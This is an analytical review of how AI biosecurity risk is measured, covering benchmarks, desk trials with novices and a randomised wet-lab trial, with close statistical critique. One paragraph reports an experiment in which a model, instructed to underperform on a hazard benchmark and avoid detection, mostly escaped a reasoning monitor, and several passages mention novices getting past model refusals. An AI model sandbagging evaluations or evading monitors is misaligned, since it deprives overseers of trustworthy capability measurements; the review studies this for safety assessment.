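*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, moves further from the exam format. Its 750 tasks were written by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. A task might require a model to interpret an experiment, design a DNA construct or judge whether a drug candidate is ready for human trials. About half of the tasks come with files such as gel images, spreadsheets or raw instrument output. The model can browse the web but gives only one reply, and an automated grader marks the reply against about 25 criteria written for that task. A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks and agreed in more than 98% of their ratings that the tasks were realistic.

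The benchmark reports the average share of points a model earns and its pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, did best of the five models tested, with an average of 57.6% and a pass rate of 36.1%. On 109 tasks it earned at least half of the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. In these cases the model often found the relevant evidence but missed a constraint or left a calculation unfinished. A novice would be less likely than a scientist to notice either problem.

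GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those with files or web links. It met 46.9% of the criteria that required an exact sequence or chemical structure, while the weakest model, Grok 4.3, met 18%. There were 171 tasks that no model passed. OpenAI built the benchmark with Tacit Labs and used it to compare its own models with competitors', so the benchmark's ranking of companies warrants some caution. Self-interest is a harder explanation for the weakness on tasks with files, because OpenAI's own models share it. Liu, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not measure AI's effect on real research, in which people can ask follow-up questions.

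Written tests of chemistry are less developed. The best documented is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions. Researchers designed WMDP to help models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and Ho and Berg think that many of its questions resemble a science quiz. Anthropic uses a separate organic chemistry test, on which Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 69%, up from the previous Claude record of 66%, according to a commentary on its system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. With the same model, scores on Anthropic's molecular biology tests rose from 67% to 70% for troubleshooting protocols but fell from 80% to 77% for understanding them. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it also uses the results as indicators for chemistry. Its chemical risk rating therefore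 depends partly on the assumption that ability in the two fields rises together.

### What a low score could rule out

When models did badly on these tests, developers had a fairly strong argument that the models were unlikely to give much uplift. A novice who attempts difficult laboratory work will run into problems, and an AI model that fails a good sample of those problems probably doesn't understand them well enough to help much.

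The argument from a high score is weaker. The person must notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for the model to diagnose it, judge the advice and carry it out. In a VCT question, an expert has already done the first two steps by choosing which details to include. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, where the VCT begins. That is plausible, but the VCT does not test whether beginners can get that far with this help.

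A small calculation shows how unequal the two arguments are. Imagine an evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would give novices substantial uplift. A model that gives substantial uplift would pass the benchmark 95% of the time. One that gives little would still pass 60% of the time, because knowing the answers is not enough. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator's estimate after a fail is

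(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 3%,

and after a pass it is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 28%.

A fail almost rules out substantial uplift, while a pass only moderately increases concern. If models improve until even those that give little uplift pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate unchanged at 20%, and the benchmark no longer provides evidence about uplift despite the higher scores.

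Ho and Berg make the same point without giving numbers. They regard a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a high score as "highly ambiguous". Companies' decisions tend to follow this logic. In 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out dangerous uplift, although it had not demonstrated any. OpenAI likewise treats GPT-6 Astra as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, after the model exceeded the thresholds on three of its four laboratory tests. OpenAI says that further laboratory trials could change that conclusion.

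Even a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer correctly. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The models were following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that they underperform without being told to. But an evaluator who sees an unexpectedly low score now has to consider whether the model underperformed deliberately.

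### After models pass the experts

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rank above every virologist in the VCT baseline, so comparing them with experts can't show how much better the newer model is. Raw scores can still rise, but they no longer correspond to any known level of human skill.

The answer key also becomes less trustworthy as models improve. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the key. When models were much weaker than experts, it was sensible to assume that the model was wrong. Now that models match the consensus more often than individual experts do, some of these mismatches may come from errors in the key, and a better model could lose points for correct answers. Resolving these cases would take a laboratory experiment or a new review by several specialists.

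Expert baselines are also often based on few answers. SecureBio's experts usually answer only part of a test. In SecureBio's results for World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

Companies sometimes use "saturated" both for a test on which a model has outscored experts and for one on which scores can rise no further. Anthropic called the VCT saturated in its report on Claude 4 because the model had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, because the best score at the time was only 43.8% and flawed questions could hardly explain the remaining errors. At a score of 57.8%, the VCT can probably still distinguish between models, but it can no longer support the claim that a leading model knows too little to help.

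### Epoch AI's critique and the distance from risk

Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no results. Ho and Berg thought the VCT considerably more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it covers tacit knowledge relevant to work with animal viruses. They still doubted that anyone could infer uplift from a test in this format.

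Ho and Berg also criticised how little companies disclosed about their other tests. For one trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the score people achieved with the internet alone. That score was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy prevents misuse but argue that it can't justify omissions like this one. They also argue that companies have an incentive to test too little or to report less than they find.

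Ho and Berg also note that no multiple-choice question tests manual skill, and that the companies' tests barely touched on whether someone could get access to a suitable laboratory. They do not think these gaps make the risk negligible, because some tacit knowledge can be put into words and many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards anyway.

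Some of this is now out of date. Ho and Berg found no clear risk thresholds for individual tests at OpenAI in 2025, but the GPT-6 Astra system card gives a threshold for each test and explains where it came from. Researchers have since run trials in working laboratories. The objection to inferring uplift from written answers still applies, because the inference is missing steps that higher scores do not supply.

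*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review by Turner (2026), a University of Virginia data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. An estimate of risk would need to include how many people might attempt an attack, how much AI changes each person's chance of success, and how much harm a successful attack would do. A written benchmark bears only on the second of these, and only on the part that depends on good advice. A ten-point rise on the VCT therefore can't be converted into even a rough percentage increase in risk without other evidence.

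### Why evaluators still use them

Ho and Berg nevertheless call benchmarks valuable, because no other kind of test makes it as easy to compare results across companies and over time. The VCT is now close to a common standard. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores, uses the VCT partly because Anthropic describes it as shared among the major companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Since the questions stay the same, the rise from o3's 43.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 57.8% is good evidence that models have improved at this kind of problem.

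Benchmarks are also fast. During one week of access to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, SecureBio ran four written tests and two sets of agent tasks, and its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. It repeated the VCT at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0% with a margin of 0.3 percentage points. A trial with human participants could not produce a result in a week, let alone one this precise.

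However, a margin that small can reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same 322 questions. If SecureBio had drawn a different 322 questions of the same kind, the score could easily have moved by about 3 points, since the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) ≈ 2.8 percentage points. This uncertainty matters little for comparing two models on the same test, but it matters for a claim about virology troubleshooting in general.

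Scores are also comparable only if everyone runs the test in the same way. SecureBio scored GPT-5.5 separately on the full VCT and on its text-only questions, and the two results can't be compared with each other. Ho and Berg note that the VCT is easier for models with a single correct option or a free-text answer than with the strict format that SecureBio recommends. A company could therefore report a higher score on the same questions without building a better model.

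## Trials in which people use AI at a desk

In a benchmark, a model answers an expert's questions directly. In a desk trial, a person decides what to ask the model and judges its replies, and a control group works without AI. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test by itself. In a desk trial published in February 2026, novices who could use o3 and several other models scored 27.7% on questions from that test, and novices without AI scored 5.1%. The novices with AI did much worse than o3's benchmark score would suggest, but most of their score depended on having the models.

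### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

That trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

Ten participants had backgrounds mostly outside science and engineering, such as English, film and psychology. They answered short questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, usually on a single longer coding task. Some people in both groups had experience testing language models, so they may have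 been better than typical novices at getting useful answers.

The eight task sets included the VCT, LAB-Bench, World Class Biology and ABC-Bench, as well as tests of molecular biology and of work with human pathogens. Participants had up to 13 hours for a six-part virology design project, but 90 minutes for each question in four of the other sets. Those with AI could consult several models and compare their answers. They sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others. All of these models are now more than a year old.

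AI users did better than the control group on seven of the eight task sets. They scored 41.3% on the human pathogen test, compared with 10.4% for the control group. They scored 77.8% on one coding task in ABC-Bench, compared with 16.7%, but neither group scored any points on another task in that set.

The 13-hour project was the exception. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI users 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for it. That is plausible, and would mean part of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding information faster. But only about 15 people attempted the project, so the result is weak evidence either way.

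### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The study's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds (right answers divided by wrong ones). It is larger than the corresponding risk ratio whenever AI helps.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The odds without AI were about 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219 ≈ 18%, which is consistent with the published figure, allowing for rounding. The risk ratio is about 17 / 5, or 3.4, and the difference is about 12 percentage points.

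The odds ratio and the risk ratio are fairly close here because both success rates are low, but the gap grows as the rates rise. If AI raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would be 4 and the risk ratio 1.6. A reader who compares this trial's odds ratio of 4.16 with another trial's risk ratio will overestimate how much more the AI helped in this one.

Even with that correction, the effect is large. The lower end of the confidence interval is far above 1, and on the tests where participants had to select every true statement, the AI users' wrong answers were also closer to the answer key. However, novices with AI had an accuracy of 17%, so they still got about five out of six of these difficult tasks wrong.

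### Novices with AI against experts

Four of the task sets had expert baselines, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The novices scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on the human pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while the novices, with or without AI, had up to 90 minutes. The extra time did little for novices without AI, who scored only 5.1% on the VCT, but it might have done more for a virologist who knew where to look. The result shows that a beginner with AI and plenty of time can match a specialist's quick answer to a written question without necessarily having the specialist's skill.

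### When models do better alone

Models working alone often did better than the people using them:

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many fields) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

On the first two tests, a participant who pasted the question into a strong model and copied the answer would probably have scored higher. The participants' notes suggest why many didn't do this. In about 83% of the sets of notes, participants described checking an AI answer against something else, and in 52% they expressed doubt about which model to believe. Checking is sensible, but a novice who can't judge the evidence may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who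 deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Part of the gap comes from comparing participants with the best model, which the researchers could identify only after scoring. Participants had to choose among strong and weaker models without knowing which would do best. On the human pathogen test, where the published comparison is with the average model, the gap disappears.

On Humanity's Last Exam, people using AI appeared to do better than the models alone, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with AI is especially valuable on open-ended questions. I doubt the result can support this. The test had only 18 questions, so a score of 27.8% means 5 correct answers, about one more than the best model's rate would give. Some participants also found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.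 Participants could also search the web, while the models in this comparison answered from a single prompt.

Comparisons can also favour people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing, estimates that human participants in one computational design test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Whether a model outperforms people therefore depends partly on how much time, computation and information each side gets.

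The trial score shows what these novices achieved with the models available to them, and comparing it with the model-alone score shows how much better they might have done by relying on the model more. People may close the gap between the two scores as they gain experience with AI, so a trial with inexperienced users could understate the uplift that the same model gives a year later.

### The 89.6% figure on safeguards

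According to the study's abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. According to the body of the paper, these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker claim.

After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph of reflections, prompted by questions such as where they had got stuck and when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating. The researchers never asked about safeguards. A language model then tagged any notes that described a struggle with refusals or safety filters. It tagged 10.4% of cases, and the 89.6% is the remainder. Someone who met several refusals but didn't mention them would therefore count as having had no difficulty.

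The denominator is also unclear. The table with this result gives it as 57 participants, but that includes people who never used AI. All 22 percentages for the AI condition match whole-number counts out of 77, which would make this figure 69 out of 77. Since the whole study had only 57 participants, each of the 77 may be one person's work on one task set, so the same person could be counted several times.

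The automated tags may also be unreliable. A separate tag called "LLM refusal" appears in 24.7% of cases with AI and 22.1% of cases without it, even though the control group had no language model to refuse them. The codebook does not define this tag, so it may mean something else, such as a participant's decision not to use AI. If it means a model's refusal, the language model that tagged the notes made many mistakes.

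Even an accurate count of complaints would be limited evidence about the safeguards. A participant might report no trouble because the question was ordinary laboratory science that no filter was meant to block, because another model answered after the first refused, or because the participant easily got around a refusal. Only the last is a clear failure of a safeguard. When the researchers ran four models on their own on the virology project, two refused most or all of the prompts, so some safeguards responded to that task, though a participant who met such a refusal could switch models.

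Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of AI in biology. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that novices with access to several models in 2025 seldom complained about safeguards while answering biology questions. The study had no group that used the same models without safeguards, so it can't show how much the safeguards lowered people's scores. A count of refusals in the study's query logs, which cover all but one research tool, would be better evidence than the notes.

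### The first trials, in 2024

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran one of the first controlled trials, using models from the summer of 2023 (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Twelve teams of three planned a hypothetical attack over seven weeks. Eight teams used one of two unnamed models and four had only the internet. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. Teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64), and no plan reached the satisfactory range. Given the spread of scores, the true effect could plausibly have ranged from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8.

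OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, in which half of each group had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, which lowers the chance of a false positive by requiring stronger evidence for each one. Critics objected to this correction, as Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without it. OpenAI also argues that missing a real danger can be much worse than raising a false alarm, which is a good reason not to conclude from a nonsignificant result that the model is safe.

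Safeguards differed between the trials and within OpenAI's trial. Both of RAND's models had them. One refused many detailed questions, and its users fell back on ordinary searches. The other answered more readily, but the teams using it spent time checking its claims. OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse and gave its students the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain could therefore have come from their knowledge, the missing safeguards or both.

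### Developers' trials since 2025

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude helped people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and the other also used a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic hired 8 to 10 participants per group through two contractors and gave them up to two days. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

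Anthropic has since tested people with more expertise. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, PhD-level biologists did a written virology task. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes a virology trial, along with one on creative biology.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two kinds of planning task, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. In this testing of 33 people, experts with AI averaged 0.64 of the available points and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully viable. Anthropic's results suggest that current models can help trained scientists as well as beginners, at least with written work.

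The ratio here is 0.64 / 0.37, or about 1.7. This is lower than the 1.97 for the older Opus 4.5, but the newer model did not necessarily help less. A perfect score with AI would give a ratio of 2.7 when the control group earns 37% of the points, compared with 4 when it earns 25%. A stronger control group can therefore make a better model look less useful, so ratios from trials with different control scores are hard to compare.

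By autumn 2026 Anthropic was relying more on expert opinion. Its conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon rests mostly on red teaming, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. The reviewers agree with the conclusion but note that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human-run tests, that the grading was subjective, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings. They recommend recruiting more experts and developing new automated tests in case human-run tests become too slow.

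Companies also make claims about uplift without publishing a comparison. Anthropic states in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its capability assessments show the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it explains as capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. This definition is stricter than the one in most trials, which also count doing the same task better or faster than with a search engine.

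### Small groups

Most of these trials are so small that a few unusual participants could change the result. If each group has nine participants and individual scores typically vary by about 20 points (the standard deviation), the group averages must differ by about 20 points for the difference to be statistically significant. A trial of that size can detect a large effect but would usually miss a moderate one.

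In RAND's trial, who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Mouton and colleagues added a team that was skilled at getting around safeguards, and it got the highest score. Judging by the chat logs, though, its members seemed to have succeeded because they read the scientific literature carefully. Two other added teams, which knew little about biology or AI, ranked last and third from last despite having a model.

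Collecting many answers does not fully solve this problem. The ten people in the non-STEM group of the Scale AI and SecureBio study produced several hundred answers, but those answers reflect the habits of only ten people. Having each person work both with and without AI was a good choice because it prevents differences in ability from being mistaken for an effect of the AI, but we still can't tell how well another ten people would have done.

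### Participants know which group they are in

Participants know whether they have AI, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and parts of their design may have made it worse. After each task without AI, they asked participants which obstacles a language model might have helped them overcome. Participants could also stop once they felt they were no longer making progress, and most of those who did the written tasks received an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers.

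The researchers think few people cheated by secretly using AI, partly because there was no bonus to earn. The lack of a bonus probably did reduce cheating, but it also gave people little reason to persist with a frustrating search. If people without AI gave up sooner than those with it, the trial would overstate uplift. Supervision was stricter in OpenAI's trial, at least for the experts, because a proctor watched their screens in person.

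OpenAI's graders didn't know which participants had used AI, though the participants themselves necessarily did. Blinding the graders doesn't remove every bias, because AI-assisted answers tend to be longer. OpenAI noted that people who rely on the internet may find a detail and not write it down, while a language model writes down almost everything. OpenAI's "completeness" score may therefore have measured how much participants recorded as well as how much they knew.

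### Written plans in place of results

In all of these trials, participants submit text or code, so graders can't tell whether a participant understood the work or could carry it out. AI makes this problem worse, because a participant can hand in a good paragraph that the model wrote.

In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task. Walsh objects that someone who made one early mistake could score about as low as someone who knew nothing. The rule reflects how experiments work, since an early failure can make everything after it useless. But it doesn't allow for the possibility that someone in a laboratory might notice the mistake and try again.

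An average score can rise without any more plans becoming workable, so OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. More people with AI than without it reached that level on almost every task, though the differences were not statistically significant. The number of very good plans matters most when a single capable person could pose the threat, but in a small group it is harder to estimate than an average.

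Participants judge their own answers poorly, which matters more in a laboratory than on a test. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, AI users who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident participants in the control group. The AI users were better calibrated, but they also reported high confidence more often.

Ho and Berg argued in 2025 that settling how much AI helps amateurs would probably require trials with physical laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues call the step from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question. Hong and colleagues designed their trial with 153 novices to test that step.

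## Randomised trials in a working laboratory

Unlike a desk trial, a bench trial tests whether the experiment works. Few researchers have run one. Los Alamos National Laboratory carried out a pilot with ten people, and in the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a trial with 153, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the larger trial, novices with AI did not differ significantly from novices without it on the main outcome, but so few people in either group succeeded that this result is easy to misread.

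### How the Active Site trial worked

Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences or engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. Most had very little laboratory experience, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience survey. The results therefore apply best to educated beginners, many with some training in biology.

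There were five tasks:

- micropipetting, a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much RNA a sample contains

The trial's core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the team kept the tasks separate and used low-risk materials, so nobody built a virus from scratch.

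Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. Staff gave safety training but no technical help. Participants could attempt a task as often as they liked and work on several at once, although they had to complete some tasks before starting others.

All participants had four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions. The team blocked AI tools for this group, including the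 AI summaries in search engines. In an exit survey, four people in the control group reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. Participants labelled their samples with codes, two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected them, and the team mixed the two groups' samples before testing. This protects against biased assessment better than in a desk trial, where a grader may recognise an AI's writing style. As in the desk trials, participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort. However, both groups reported similar effort and frustration, and 64 people in each group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

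The team also pre-registered the trial, publicly recording its main outcome before participants began. This prevents researchers from looking at several results and presenting the most striking one as the main finding. The team registered a detailed analysis plan later, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. Hong and colleagues made two changes before they knew the groups' results. They replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts. After the sessions had ended, they also lowered the standard for success in virus production, because the quantities of material they had supplied made the original standard unrealistic.

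The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, was one of three funders. It and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board. According to the paper, the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

### Four successes against five

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it:

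4 / 77 ≈ 5.2%

5 / 76 ≈ 6.6%

risk ratio = (4 / 77) / (5 / 76) ≈ 0.79.

The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower. These figures include everyone assigned to either group, and the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions count as failures. This keeps the groups comparable, because people who finish a trial may differ from those who leave.

The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. The P value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test of whether the AI group did better, so a high value is expected when that group did slightly worse.

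The comparison depends on only nine people who succeeded. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 6 of 77, or 7.8%, and the risk ratio 1.18 instead of 0.79. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial team, also warns that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

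Based on pilot work, the team had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, far more than actually did. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large 90% of the time, so the trial was the right size for the result the team expected.

The shortfall came from molecular cloning and virus production. The planners assumed that 58.5% of the control group would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. In the third task, cell culture, 55% succeeded, which was close to the assumed 53%, although the paper describes the rate as much higher than anticipated. Because a participant had to complete all three tasks, the two low rates held the overall success rate down to 6.6%.

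The small number of successes sharply reduced the trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate from the control group's 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17%. So if AI had nearly doubled the share of novices who completed the core tasks, the trial would have failed to detect the effect about two times out of three.

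With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. Seven or eight successes would have suggested some uplift, and ten would have been twice the control group's total, but each result would still have counted as "no significant difference".

The planners expected AI to raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a difference of 21.6 percentage points and a ratio of about 2.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, so it is unlikely that these models enabled more than about 7 extra novices in every 100 to complete the core tasks under these conditions. But the confidence interval for the ratio includes 2.1, so the trial can't rule out a doubling of a low success rate.

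Which of the two matters more depends on how many people attempt such work. If 1,000 people with this background tried, an extra 7 successes per 100 would mean 70 more successes, so a difference that looks small in a trial could matter. If hardly anyone tried, even doubling the success rate might add less than one success.

### Results for each task

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks:

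| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants, though cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts rather than the control group's four.

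The evidence for uplift in cell culture is therefore reasonable but not strong. The test was one-sided, and a conventional two-sided test would roughly double the P values. The team also did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each involves a separate skill. That is defensible, but testing more tasks makes it more likely that one will look promising by chance. The success rate, time taken and number of attempts all suggest uplift, but they come from the same people, so they are not three independent findings.

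Risk ratios for easy and hard tasks are also difficult to compare. Since 77.6% of the control group passed micropipetting, the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.29 even if everyone with AI had passed. The ratio for RNA quantification could have been much higher, but so few people completed the task that the estimate is very imprecise.

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped some participants more than others, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Previous experience with biology or AI did not clearly change the effect, though a trial with little power to detect an overall effect has even less power to detect differences between subgroups. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding. Access to AI had a similar association with success on the same task, with an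 odds ratio that works out at about 1.8.

### The pooled estimate

The team combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, starting with weak assumptions about the size of the effect and updating them with the data. The model accounted for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between participants. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task of this kind was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps was 85.5%.

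If 20% of novices could complete some task with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.42 would mean that about 28% could do so with AI. The ends of the interval would correspond to about 15% and 52%. This interval, which is for a typical single task, happens to have the same upper end (2.62) as the interval for the main outcome, completing all three core tasks.

The observed ratio for completing all three core tasks was 0.79, but the model's estimate is in the opposite direction, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), because it also takes into account the AI group's better results on other tasks. That is sensible if AI helps in broadly similar ways across laboratory work. If AI is good at explaining how to look after cells but poor at helping with DNA assembly, the estimate for the core tasks may be too optimistic. Over three-quarters of all successes in the trial came from micropipetting and cell culture,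 so these easier tasks strongly influence the pooled figures.

Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. They describe it as post hoc, so it should carry less weight than a pre-registered result. Three other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the result is less likely to depend on one technical choice. I think that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that a fourfold effect on the average task is very unlikely.

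### Progress through intermediate steps

A pass-or-fail score treats someone who never started a task in the same way as someone who failed at the last step. The team therefore divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting the right materials and producing a first usable result, and counted how many people in each group reached each one. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead on 16.)

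The steps are far from independent, so a lead on at least 21 of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a few extra people who start a task can put their group ahead at every later step. The same people also appear in all four tasks. If each step were instead a separate coin toss, one group would have only about a 1 in 180,000 chance of leading on that many.

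A second Bayesian analysis deals with part of this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached in each task. It estimates the probability that the AI group tended to get further at between 81% and 96% across the four tasks. These results are consistent with a benefit, but much less conclusive than the coin-toss figure.

The choice of steps also affects the count. Before the trial, the team registered one intermediate milestone for each task. The AI group did better on most of these. For RNA quantification, 18.2% of the AI group reached the milestone, compared with 9.2% of the control group. But for virus production, ten people in each group reached it, so the AI group's rate was very slightly lower (13.0% against 13.2%). The 22-step analysis used a more lenient standard at that stage, and the AI group was ahead by that standard.

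Partial progress matters if it leads to success later. Eight weeks is a short time for a beginner, and people who were further along when the trial ended might have succeeded with another month. Hong and colleagues suggest this possibility, but the trial could not test it. The molecular cloning results are a reason for caution, because the AI group led at every step except the one that counted as success.

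### A trial without safety classifiers

The trial used models with the AI companies' safety classifiers switched off. It therefore measured how capable the models were when novices used them, not how much help a member of the public would have got from the product on sale.

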